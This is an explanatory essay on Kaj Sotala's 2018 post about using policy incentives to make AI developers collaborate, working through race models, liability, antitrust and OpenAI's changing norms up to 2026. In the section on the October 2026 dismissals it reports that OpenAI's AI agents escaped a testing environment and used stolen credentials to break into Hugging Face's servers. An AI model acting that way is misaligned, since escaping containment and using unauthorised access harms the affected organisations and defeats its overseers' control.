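# Kaj Sotala's "Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI" and cooperation in a world of many AI developers and systems

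## The 2018 post and the race it was meant to prevent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) similarly describes it as a system that "equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". People who study the risks of AGI have long worried about an AI race, a contest between developers to build it first. If developers gain by being first, each has a reason to spend less on safety, and the winner may be whoever took the least care. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* is a short essay on how to prevent such a race by making AI research more cooperative well before anyone builds AGI. Kaj Sotala posted it on 29 June 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers read.

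Sotala, a Finnish researcher and writer, worked at the time for the Foundational Research Institute, a small organisation that studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, including suffering that advanced AI might cause. Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had earlier written a long survey of proposals for dealing with catastrophic risk from AGI.

The post was very probably an entry for the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for new ideas on making AI systems do what people intend. A comment linking to it appeared in the contest's entry thread one minute after the post went up, and the round closed the next day. It did not win. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the contest, had entries from 12 participants and divided $10,000 between Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner. The deadline may explain why the post feels unfinished. For example, Sotala introduces its central proposal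 with "So my idea is something like".

Sotala asks whether government policy, or something like it, could push today's machine learning researchers towards collaboration. An external incentive is a reward or penalty set from outside a group, such as a law, a liability rule or a tariff. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group behave, which the group itself maintains. Sotala proposes finding the external incentives that would make present-day AI companies and researchers more collaborative, then using policy to put them in place so that the field comes to treat collaboration as a norm. The plan relies on the field that one day builds AGI inheriting that norm from today's field.

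### Why talk of a race might do harm

The post opens with a long quotation from a five-page 2018 paper by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. The paper jointly won the best paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* distinguishes an actual race to develop AI from the habit of describing AI development as a race. It argues that both are dangerous because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely.

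The simplest explanation for how talk alone could have such effects is that people act on what they believe about their rivals. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, note that belief in a race can do damage whether or not the race is real, because some developers will feel obliged to skimp on precautions to "win". Race rhetoric also carries a political risk, according to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines: ethical considerations may come to look like "impediments", which developers then remove.

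Events since 2018 fit the political route fairly well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used a race with China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The lobbying is documented, but the article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it continues the 2018 thesis more than it independently tests it. It is harder to say how far the story of a race is false. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, but also reports that the heads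 of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, with research groups competing for a small pool of talent and states announcing plans to lead.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed countering the race narrative with one in which safety depends on cooperation. Sotala quotes their example of self-driving cars. Every manufacturer needs to know how its vehicles behave across a wide range of roads, weather and mishaps, but none sees all of them. The companies would all benefit from pooling their expertise and data, including records of accidents and near-accidents. The case for pooling is stronger because the research and testing needed to make such a system safe may cost more and take longer than getting the technology to work. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought wider recognition of this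 could be "a powerful tool" for dispelling the race narrative, and they saw encouraging signs in bodies such as the Partnership on AI, an industry group that had made collaboration on safety-critical AI one of its themes.

For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of self-driving companies who work with crash and near-crash records. They found that the companies rarely share these records beyond what regulators require, which is often little more than the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. One obstacle is that the datasets are expensive to curate and reveal how a company improves its models, which makes sharing them sensitive even within a single firm. The other is that the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property and a competitive edge. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that a lack of incentives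 limits sharing more than a lack of tools does. Twelve interviews are a small sample, but they come from the industry that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh chose as their example, and they suggest that recognising the value of cooperation is not enough to make a company cooperate. In his post, Sotala goes further and asks what would make cooperation profitable.

### The race as an equation

Sotala describes a collective action problem. Most people, including AI developers, do not want to destroy the world, but they can easily end up in a situation where "everyone has a rational incentive to do something that nobody wants". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already modelled such a situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their mathematical model is simple enough to work through by hand.

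Some number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ (mu). Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

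A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much less it values a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Safety never varies by more than 1, so a mediocre team can get to the front by taking risks when μ, the range of capability, is small. When μ is large, differences in capability far outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

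Now suppose that no team knows any capability, its own included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the actual position in 2013, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would turn out to be. Better information, they found, can make matters worse.) All the teams face the same choice, so they settle on the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Let one team shave a sliver, ε, off its safety. Three things follow:

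- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s·e to it: s for its own success, less s(1 − e) for the rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The expected cost is ε/n.

The teams stop shaving when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

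s = μ / (e·n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium: no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Here are some values.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
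| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the two bitter rivals in the top row both start at full safety, either can raise its expected payoff by giving up 0.01 of safety. It gains 0.01 from better odds of winning and loses 0.005 from the higher risk of disaster. Both teams keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another such cut are both 0.005. Each still wins half the time, but half of all wins now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would be better off under an agreement to stay at full safety, but each would have a reason to break it.

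Halving either enmity or the number of teams doubles the safety level in the formula, up to the cap. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They see less scope for changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks gives a team little advantage. In this model, the collaborative norms that Sotala hopes for would mainly lower enmity.

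The model also makes the worry about race talk more precise, because a team chooses its safety level based on the n and e it believes in. A developer with no rivals has no reason to choose a safety level below s = 1. If it wrongly believes it has one bitter rival, it drops to 0.5 (with μ = 1) and accepts an even chance of disaster. The case has some basis in fact. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*'s reporting, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could not match it without billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

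### What the equation leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have imprecise information about capability, dislike some rivals more than others, cannot be sure how safe their systems are, and adjust as they go instead of reaching an equilibrium immediately.

The uncertainty about safety may be the most serious of these. In the model, a team picks s knowing exactly what risk it is accepting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also predicts that a race between the United States and China would shorten the time available for safety research, draw resources away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on what remains. The 2013 model leaves out this last effect because it holds enmity fixed however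 hard the teams race, so its formula is too optimistic if racing increases enmity.

The model has only one round, so no team in it can see that it is losing, and people seem to respond strongly to falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development over the course of a race. Those who had fallen behind leaned further towards the unsafe option, and participants were also influenced by their opponent's earlier choices. The boards of AI companies may behave differently from players in a laboratory game, but the result suggests that average enmity across a field matters less than what the team in second place decides to do.

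The model also assumes that the prize for building the first AI is decisive power. This makes it a model of a unipolar scenario, in which one AI system or project holds such power. In a multipolar scenario, with power spread over several AI systems or their owners, coming second might be quite tolerable, and developers would continue to deal with one another after the race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that although developers are going fast, doing so is not clearly good for them even on selfish grounds, in which case calling it an arms race is a mistake. The equation partly accounts for this objection, because whenever μ is at least as large as e·n, no team gains by cutting safety, and any team that does so has misjudged its own interest. Whether AI developers are in that position is an empirical question.

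The omission most relevant to Sotala's proposal is that nobody in the model can reward care or punish carelessness. Han and colleagues built a race that allows for both. Two developers meet over many rounds, and in each round they choose between playing safe, which is slower and takes extra resources, and playing unsafe, which is faster and needs none. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, unless a disaster wipes out the gains of a developer that ignored precautions. When the prize is large enough, the outcome depends on the probability of that disaster. Developers choose safety unprompted when the probability is high, and unsafe development is better even for society as a whole when it is low. In between, society would do better with safe development, but developers tend toward unsafe development anyway. If a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, this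 middle range runs from a disaster risk of about 33% to one of about 78%.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Han and colleagues found that this strategy made no difference in their model of the race, so they turned to rewards and penalties. In the model, careful developers reward and penalize others themselves and lose some of their own speed each time, whereas Sotala would rely on the law for much of this.

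## How outside incentives are supposed to become lasting norms

The rewards and penalties in Han and colleagues' model work only while someone keeps handing them out. Sotala wanted something more durable, and his argument for it has four premises:

1. External incentives shape a group's internal norms.
2. Policy can create incentives that favour collaboration in today's AI field.
3. Norms outlast the incentives that produced them.
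4. The field that builds AGI will descend from today's field and keep its norms.

Sotala states the last two premises cautiously. In *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* he writes that a culture "may stay alive" when outside conditions change, and that the future field will inherit today's norms "to the extent that" it descends from today's field. But the plan needs both premises. If norms fade along with the incentives, governments have to keep the incentives in force until someone builds AGI, and the proposal becomes ordinary regulation. If a different set of people builds AGI, the norms survive only among people who aren't building it. Whether policy can favour collaboration at all is a separate question that depends on the particular laws.

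### Accident law and safety culture

Sotala's example is employer liability. When the law holds a company responsible for workplace accidents, the company has a reason to reduce them. Written rules aren't enough, because managers can't watch everything, so the company also has a reason to build a culture in which everyone takes safety seriously. New workers learn that culture from existing ones. Sotala suggests that the culture then has "a life of its own" and may survive a change in the law.

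This is plausible for accidents, where a company that prevents them keeps most of the benefit through fewer claims and fewer lost days. But a company that collaborates gives part of the benefit to its rivals, a difference Sotala does not discuss. Safety culture can therefore grow inside a single firm, while a norm of collaboration needs several firms to hold it at once. For example, the self-driving companies that Sandhaus and colleagues studied rarely share their crash data.

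The post's first commenter agreed that a cooperative mindset was very important, but doubted that economic incentives or government policy could realistically produce one, and asked for a precedent. Sotala suggested civil engineering, which as he understood it has a strong safety culture partly because accidents that killed many people drew the attention of regulators and insurers. He did not know how much of the reform came from outside pressure and how much from people "generally shaping up and not wanting to kill more people". He guessed that outside pressure had played a major role, because as far as he knew, people had foreseen several of the disasters well in advance.

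That reason supports Sotala's premise that incentives matter a great deal, but it weakens the premise that a norm of collaboration would last. If engineers who had no wish to kill anyone left a known danger in place because of their incentives, then their good intentions gave way under pressure, and a norm of collaboration might too. Civil engineering can't show whether a norm would survive without outside incentives, because regulators and insurers have stayed involved throughout. A proper test would need a place where lawmakers introduced liability, accidents fell, and lawmakers later weakened the liability. If accidents stayed low after that, the safety culture would no longer have depended on the original incentive. Sotala cites no such case. He was answering a comment, and his use of phrases like "my understanding" and "I would guess" suggests he didn't put much weight on the example.

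*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) offers a more modest version of the first premise. It lists economic incentives among the tools for encouraging high safety standards. Governments, philanthropists, industry and consumers can all create these incentives, which can "increase attention to particular norms". But a company can attend to a norm without adopting it. It may attend closely because a customer or regulator cares about the norm, and drop it when they stop caring.

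### Rules that people resent

Outside pressure can also make things worse. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, separates extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward AI researchers from outside, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to build beneficial AI. Whether an extrinsic measure works can depend on how people react to it. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed even though the authorities rarely enforce them, while a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Incentives can provoke a backlash too. American environmentalists have long favoured pollution taxes in the hope that industry would mind them less than outright limits, but industry has largely managed to avoid the taxes too. Baum adds that catastrophic AI poses a particular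 difficulty, because there might be no penalty large enough to cover the damage and, in the extreme case, nobody would be alive to collect it.

Sotala draws on Baum's warning that developers who see safety regulations as pointless annoyances may come to resent them. Everitt and colleagues summarize Baum as arguing that regulation may lead AI researchers to look for ways around it, and that measures that make them want to build safe AI are more likely to be effective. Baum's suggestions include groups and conferences that openly promote safe AI, and assurances that a focus on safety does not threaten anyone's job. Baum also suggests having researchers state publicly that they care about safety and reminding them when they fall short, so that discomfort at the inconsistency brings their beliefs closer to what they said.

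The law requiring owners to clean up after their dogs probably works because most owners already thought they should. If so, a law can strengthen a norm more easily than it can create one, which is a problem for a plan that starts with the law. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), cooperation has to precede effective regulation, and rules should be ones that AI developers would want or find easy to follow. In Sotala's plan, incentives come first and lead to cooperation.

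Sotala responds to the problem of resentment by proposing that developers help design the incentives. He calls it patronising to ask how to make AI developers "understand that they shouldn't destroy the world", because they already have no wish to. His proposed mechanisms would help them act on that preference when their incentives work against it. This partly addresses Baum's concern, since developers are less likely to resent a rule they helped write.

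It does less to resolve disagreement over means. A developer can sincerely want to avoid a disaster and still conclude that the safest course is to build AGI before somebody careless does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes this reasoning to the leaders of AI companies, who warn of catastrophe and present their own speed as the remedy. If such a developer were asked to help design incentives, it might well ask for ones that slow down other developers.

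A reviewer who surveyed the year's AI safety research for donors in December 2018 made one criticism of Sotala's post, that it is not clear how to encourage these norms. The criticism is fair, because Sotala lists several kinds of law and sketches how one of them, privacy law, might push companies towards common standards, but doesn't show how any of them would produce a lasting norm. The reviewer also expected that researchers who see safety law as an imposition would be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily. The only field the reviewer could think of whose scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety rules was nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists themselves.

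### What happened to the field's norms after 2018

The fourth premise (norm inheritance) is the easiest to check against events, and half of it has held up well. OpenAI and DeepMind were leading AI companies when Sotala wrote and still are, and today's language models build on methods that Google and OpenAI published in 2017 and 2018. If AGI comes from these companies, it will come from the field that Sotala was writing about.

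The economics of that field have since changed, and any norm that researchers held in 2018 has had to compete with large financial incentives. Less than a decade ago, as Transformer notes, a university lab could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. By 2025, a leading model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

OpenAI promised in its Charter to help a rival project under certain conditions. Willison (2026) dates the Charter to April 2018, two months before Sotala's post. OpenAI was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. According to the text in the policy archive AGORA, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even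 chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI promised to reduce its enmity towards such a project to zero.

The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and it included no penalty for staying in the race. OpenAI did not back the promise with what *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* calls a commitment mechanism, an incentive that a company deliberately creates for itself to keep a promise so that others will believe it.

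In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out a new statement of OpenAI's principles in *Our principles*. Euronews (2026) compared it with the 2018 document and found that the new statement does not mention stepping aside for another project. It does include a pledge to be transparent about when and how the principles change. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by the five new principles. A rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help now, although omitting the promise from a new document does not revoke it. The day after the new principles appeared, Willison noted the apparent end of another arrangement tied to AGI, a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Commitments that take effect only near AGI seem easy to make early and tempting to renegotiate as the date approaches.

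Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, would be the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance. But *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) describes a deep schism between the two companies that has led to a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. OpenAI still supports some cooperation. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards, though they also write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Shared standards would let every company keep competing, which is a much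 smaller concession than the one in the Charter.

According to Transformer, publishing norms at DeepMind and OpenAI shifted around 2022. Both had been fairly welcoming to basic research until they began to commercialise their products and restricted what staff could publish or post online. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there was still room for research without a commercial use even as the business was starting up. Another former employee described the later review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and the prospect of refusal affected which projects people took on.

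The timing suggests a commercial cause, but there may be others. OpenAI had already said in the Charter that it expected to cut back on conventional publishing, and there are legitimate safety reasons for withholding some research. Those reasons make it harder to defend what the former employees describe. One of them told Transformer that OpenAI set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides, a difference that concern about dangerous information wouldn't explain.

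Safety teams inside OpenAI had a similar history. The Next Web recounts that the company announced its Superalignment team in 2023, pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Reorganisations can have innocent reasons, but Leike described the decline of the kind of culture that Sotala expected to sustain itself.

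### The October 2026 dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had been working closely with people outside the company. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which for current models largely means that people can check a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes while working out an answer. Balesni's work was much the kind of cooperation between rivals that Sotala had hoped for.

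OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a story on ABC News. OpenAI said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and gave no further details of the breach.

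The researchers tell it differently. Korbak said that the reason given was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give more particulars:

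- The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for it while the work went on.
- Balesni understood that senior people supported the cross-company work, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes.

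They also deny having leaked information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. If OpenAI had clear policies and the three broke them, the episode shows very little about norms. If the researchers are right, they were following working norms from the company's early days, and those norms didn't protect them once management disagreed. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals make them worry that "the norms inside OpenAI are shifting", and that former colleagues now have to guess what is allowed.

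Cooperation with outside evaluators survived. The letter had urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. The arrangement includes protocols on employee discussions, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These written rules now cover some of the matters for which Korbak had relied on custom.

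### Whether the norms failed or the incentives changed

A defender of norm inheritance could say that none of this counts against it, because no government had put Sotala's incentives in place and the companies adjusted as the money at stake grew enormously. That is probably the best explanation of what happened to the Charter promise and to publication, and it fits well with his first premise, that external incentives shape norms. It helps his plan less, because the plan needed norms that would last after the incentives changed. The pull towards racing is likely to be strongest just before someone builds AGI, when a norm of collaboration would matter most.

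Still, these events are a harsher test than Sotala's workplace example, in which the law changes and the pressure for safety weakens. In AI, commercial pressure began to push against safety. The norms were also new and voluntary, and a norm backed by twenty years of legal liability might have lasted longer. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, so we can't tell from it how the whole field behaved.

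Within OpenAI, the norms seem to have lasted better among staff than in management's decisions. Wang worked on a report about trustworthy AI development as an intern in 2019, returned in 2025 and later coined the term "pacing", which the petition *Pacing the Frontier* adopted. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Transformer reports that friendships and former jobs link people in the safety community across companies and nonprofits, which makes it easier to share information. Researchers may well pass on collaborative norms much as Sotala expected, but they do not decide when a company releases a model, what it lets them publish or whether it stays in a race. Incentives meant to change those decisions would have to reach executives and investors too, and on the evidence so far they would have to stay in force until someone builds AGI.

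## Which laws and policies could reward cooperation

*Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* lists codes of conduct, intellectual property law, antitrust law, tort law, and international agreements or tariffs as policy tools. Sotala got these from a conversation with James Miller, probably the LessWrong user of that name who teaches undergraduate game theory, and added privacy law himself.

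Some of these laws and policies would reward developers only for being cautious, but not for cooperating, for example by pooling accident records or holding back a model until it passes a common test.

### When cooperating pays

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Two companies each choose between developing responsibly and cutting corners. A company's payoff is a if both are responsible, b if it alone is responsible, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. If it believes the other will be responsible with probability p, then being responsible is the better choice when

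p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Developers therefore have more reason to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more when everyone is careful (a), lose less from being careful alone (b), gain less from exploiting a careful rival (c), or do worse when everyone cuts corners (d).

Suppose two companies each get a = 4 if both develop AI responsibly and d = 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets c = 5 and the other gets b = 0. Both companies prefer 4 to 2, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so no amount of trust helps. Now suppose a law reduces the payoff from cutting corners by 1.5, which lowers c to 3.5 and d to 0.5. A company then does better by developing responsibly if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the government also gives 0.5 to a company that is responsible while its rival cuts corners,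 responsible development is the better choice for a company that sees any chance of its rival reciprocating.

"Cooperation" here is weaker than the collaboration Sotala wanted. A company cooperates by maintaining its spending on safety because it expects others to do the same, and it can still compete in every other way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the drug industry avoids a race to the bottom in roughly this way, because regulation, liability and the market have made unsafe products expensive enough to deter companies from selling them.

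### Liability

Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, lowers c and d directly, because a company that cuts corners can expect to pay for the damage. Sotala returned to tort law in the comments on his post, writing that if an AI system got out of control and killed people, courts would apply existing laws. He didn't know whether those laws encouraged the right behaviour, but he said nobody had designed them to do so.

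The European Union has since changed some of its liability rules. Its Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Where technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

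Strict liability of this kind rewards caution but does not reward a company for helping its rivals, and it may discourage sharing. If a company circulates a record of a near-accident, that record is evidence of what the company knew, and the directive lets courts order the disclosure of evidence. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Companies that pool what they know about failures add to that knowledge and so narrow their own defence. These effects may be small, but they work against the cooperation that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended for self-driving cars.

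Liability also works poorly for the largest accidents. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has reason to give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. And liability applies only after the harm has occurred. If AI progress is very fast or comes in sudden jumps, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect that measures taken in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may be more effective.

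### Antitrust law

Companies in a price war would all gain by agreeing to stop, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements, because customers benefit from the lower prices. Companies racing to cut safety would also all gain by agreeing to stop, but their race harms the public too. Regulators have difficulty distinguishing an agreement to be careful from an agreement to give customers less.

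American companies have had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones only in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

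According to Lawfare, AI companies fear that cooperating on safety will bring an antitrust investigation. Some evidence suggests that this fear has prevented cooperation, but it is weak. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they tested only models that were already public, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage joint work on unreleased ones. The companies could easily have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

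The risk became more concrete in September 2026. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove that the companies made such an agreement. But private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a modest chance that the companies would lose lowers *a*, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

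One remedy is to exempt safety agreements from the law. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different way to structure safety talks. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill with a narrower exemption, which Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes as covering AI companies that share information about threats.

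It isn't clear that companies need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate in mid-November about whether competitors who agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection.

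The narrow exemption seems better because it would cover much of what safety researchers want companies to share, without letting a few of the largest developers decide together how quickly everyone else gets new products. But both versions only remove a penalty for cooperating and don't reward it. A company that regards its safety data as a competitive advantage, as the self-driving companies did, would still keep the data to itself.

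### Patents, privacy and tariffs

Intellectual property law affects how much a developer gains by being first. If it can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, it captures more of the market, which raises c. Stronger protection therefore makes a race worse. Weaker protection, or a duty to license important patents to rivals, would reduce the loss from coming second. But companies that no longer trust patents could keep their inventions secret instead of publishing them, as a patent requires.

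Developers could get a similar effect by contract. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield mention agreements to distribute the economic gains from winning the race. Such an agreement raises b and lowers c, because a careful company that loses still gets a share and a careless one that wins has to give some away. In the race model's terms, it reduces enmity. Governments could encourage these agreements through tax or licensing rules, which would come closer to paying companies to cooperate than anything else on the list. The agreements would also give competitors a financial stake in one another's success, which antitrust authorities distrust.

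Sotala's privacy example relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which had come into force a month before his post. It gives people a right to contest significant, fully automated decisions about them. A company whose decisions may end up in court wants to know in advance what explanation a judge will accept. Sotala suggests that companies might therefore cooperate on shared standards, and he points to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and colleagues on how a legal right to an explanation could be met.

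This mechanism is more promising than it first looks, because a common standard is worth more to each company the more widely others use it, so companies gain little by defecting. But they would be cooperating on what they must tell customers whose loans they refused, and they could do that for years without learning to share anything about dangerous capabilities. Privacy law can also hinder pooling data, since footage of a near-accident may show identifiable people. A commenter on the post proposed using blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, but didn't give a more specific example when asked.

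A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move, and governments that want to keep it may compete to offer looser ones. International agreements and tariffs address this weakness in national laws. A tariff on AI services from countries with lax rules would remove some of the gain from moving, but it would penalise carelessness without rewarding cooperation, and the targeted country might well retaliate. On treaties, Han and colleagues point to agreements on climate, timber and fisheries, where the parties' autonomy made compliance hard to monitor and enforce. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest a reward more specific to AI, which is early access to the newest generation of computing power. Developers want computing power badly enough for this to matter, but giving it to careful developers also speeds them up.

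### Penalties and rewards in a simulated race

In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, rewards speed up careful developers and penalties slow down careless ones. Developers tend to copy whoever does best, so careful developers tend to displace careless ones once the probability of a disaster is high enough. The table gives this threshold probability, calculated from the model's equations for a careful speed of 1, a careless speed of 1.5, a very large prize and a race that would last 100 rounds at careful speed.

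| What careful developers do | Disaster risk above which care wins out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Penalise: both sides lose 1.0 of speed | 60% |
| Penalise: both sides lose 1.5 of speed | 33% |
| Reward: recipient gains 3.0, giver loses 1.5 | 44% |

The harsher penalty stops the careless developer completely, and the developer that imposes it makes no progress either. It works because careful developers still do well against each other. It also works across the model's whole middle range, where developers left alone are too careless.

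A careful developer does best by accepting rewards without giving any, so developers who give them stay rare, although even a few can help careful development spread. A government that paid for the rewards would avoid this problem, but the model doesn't include governments.

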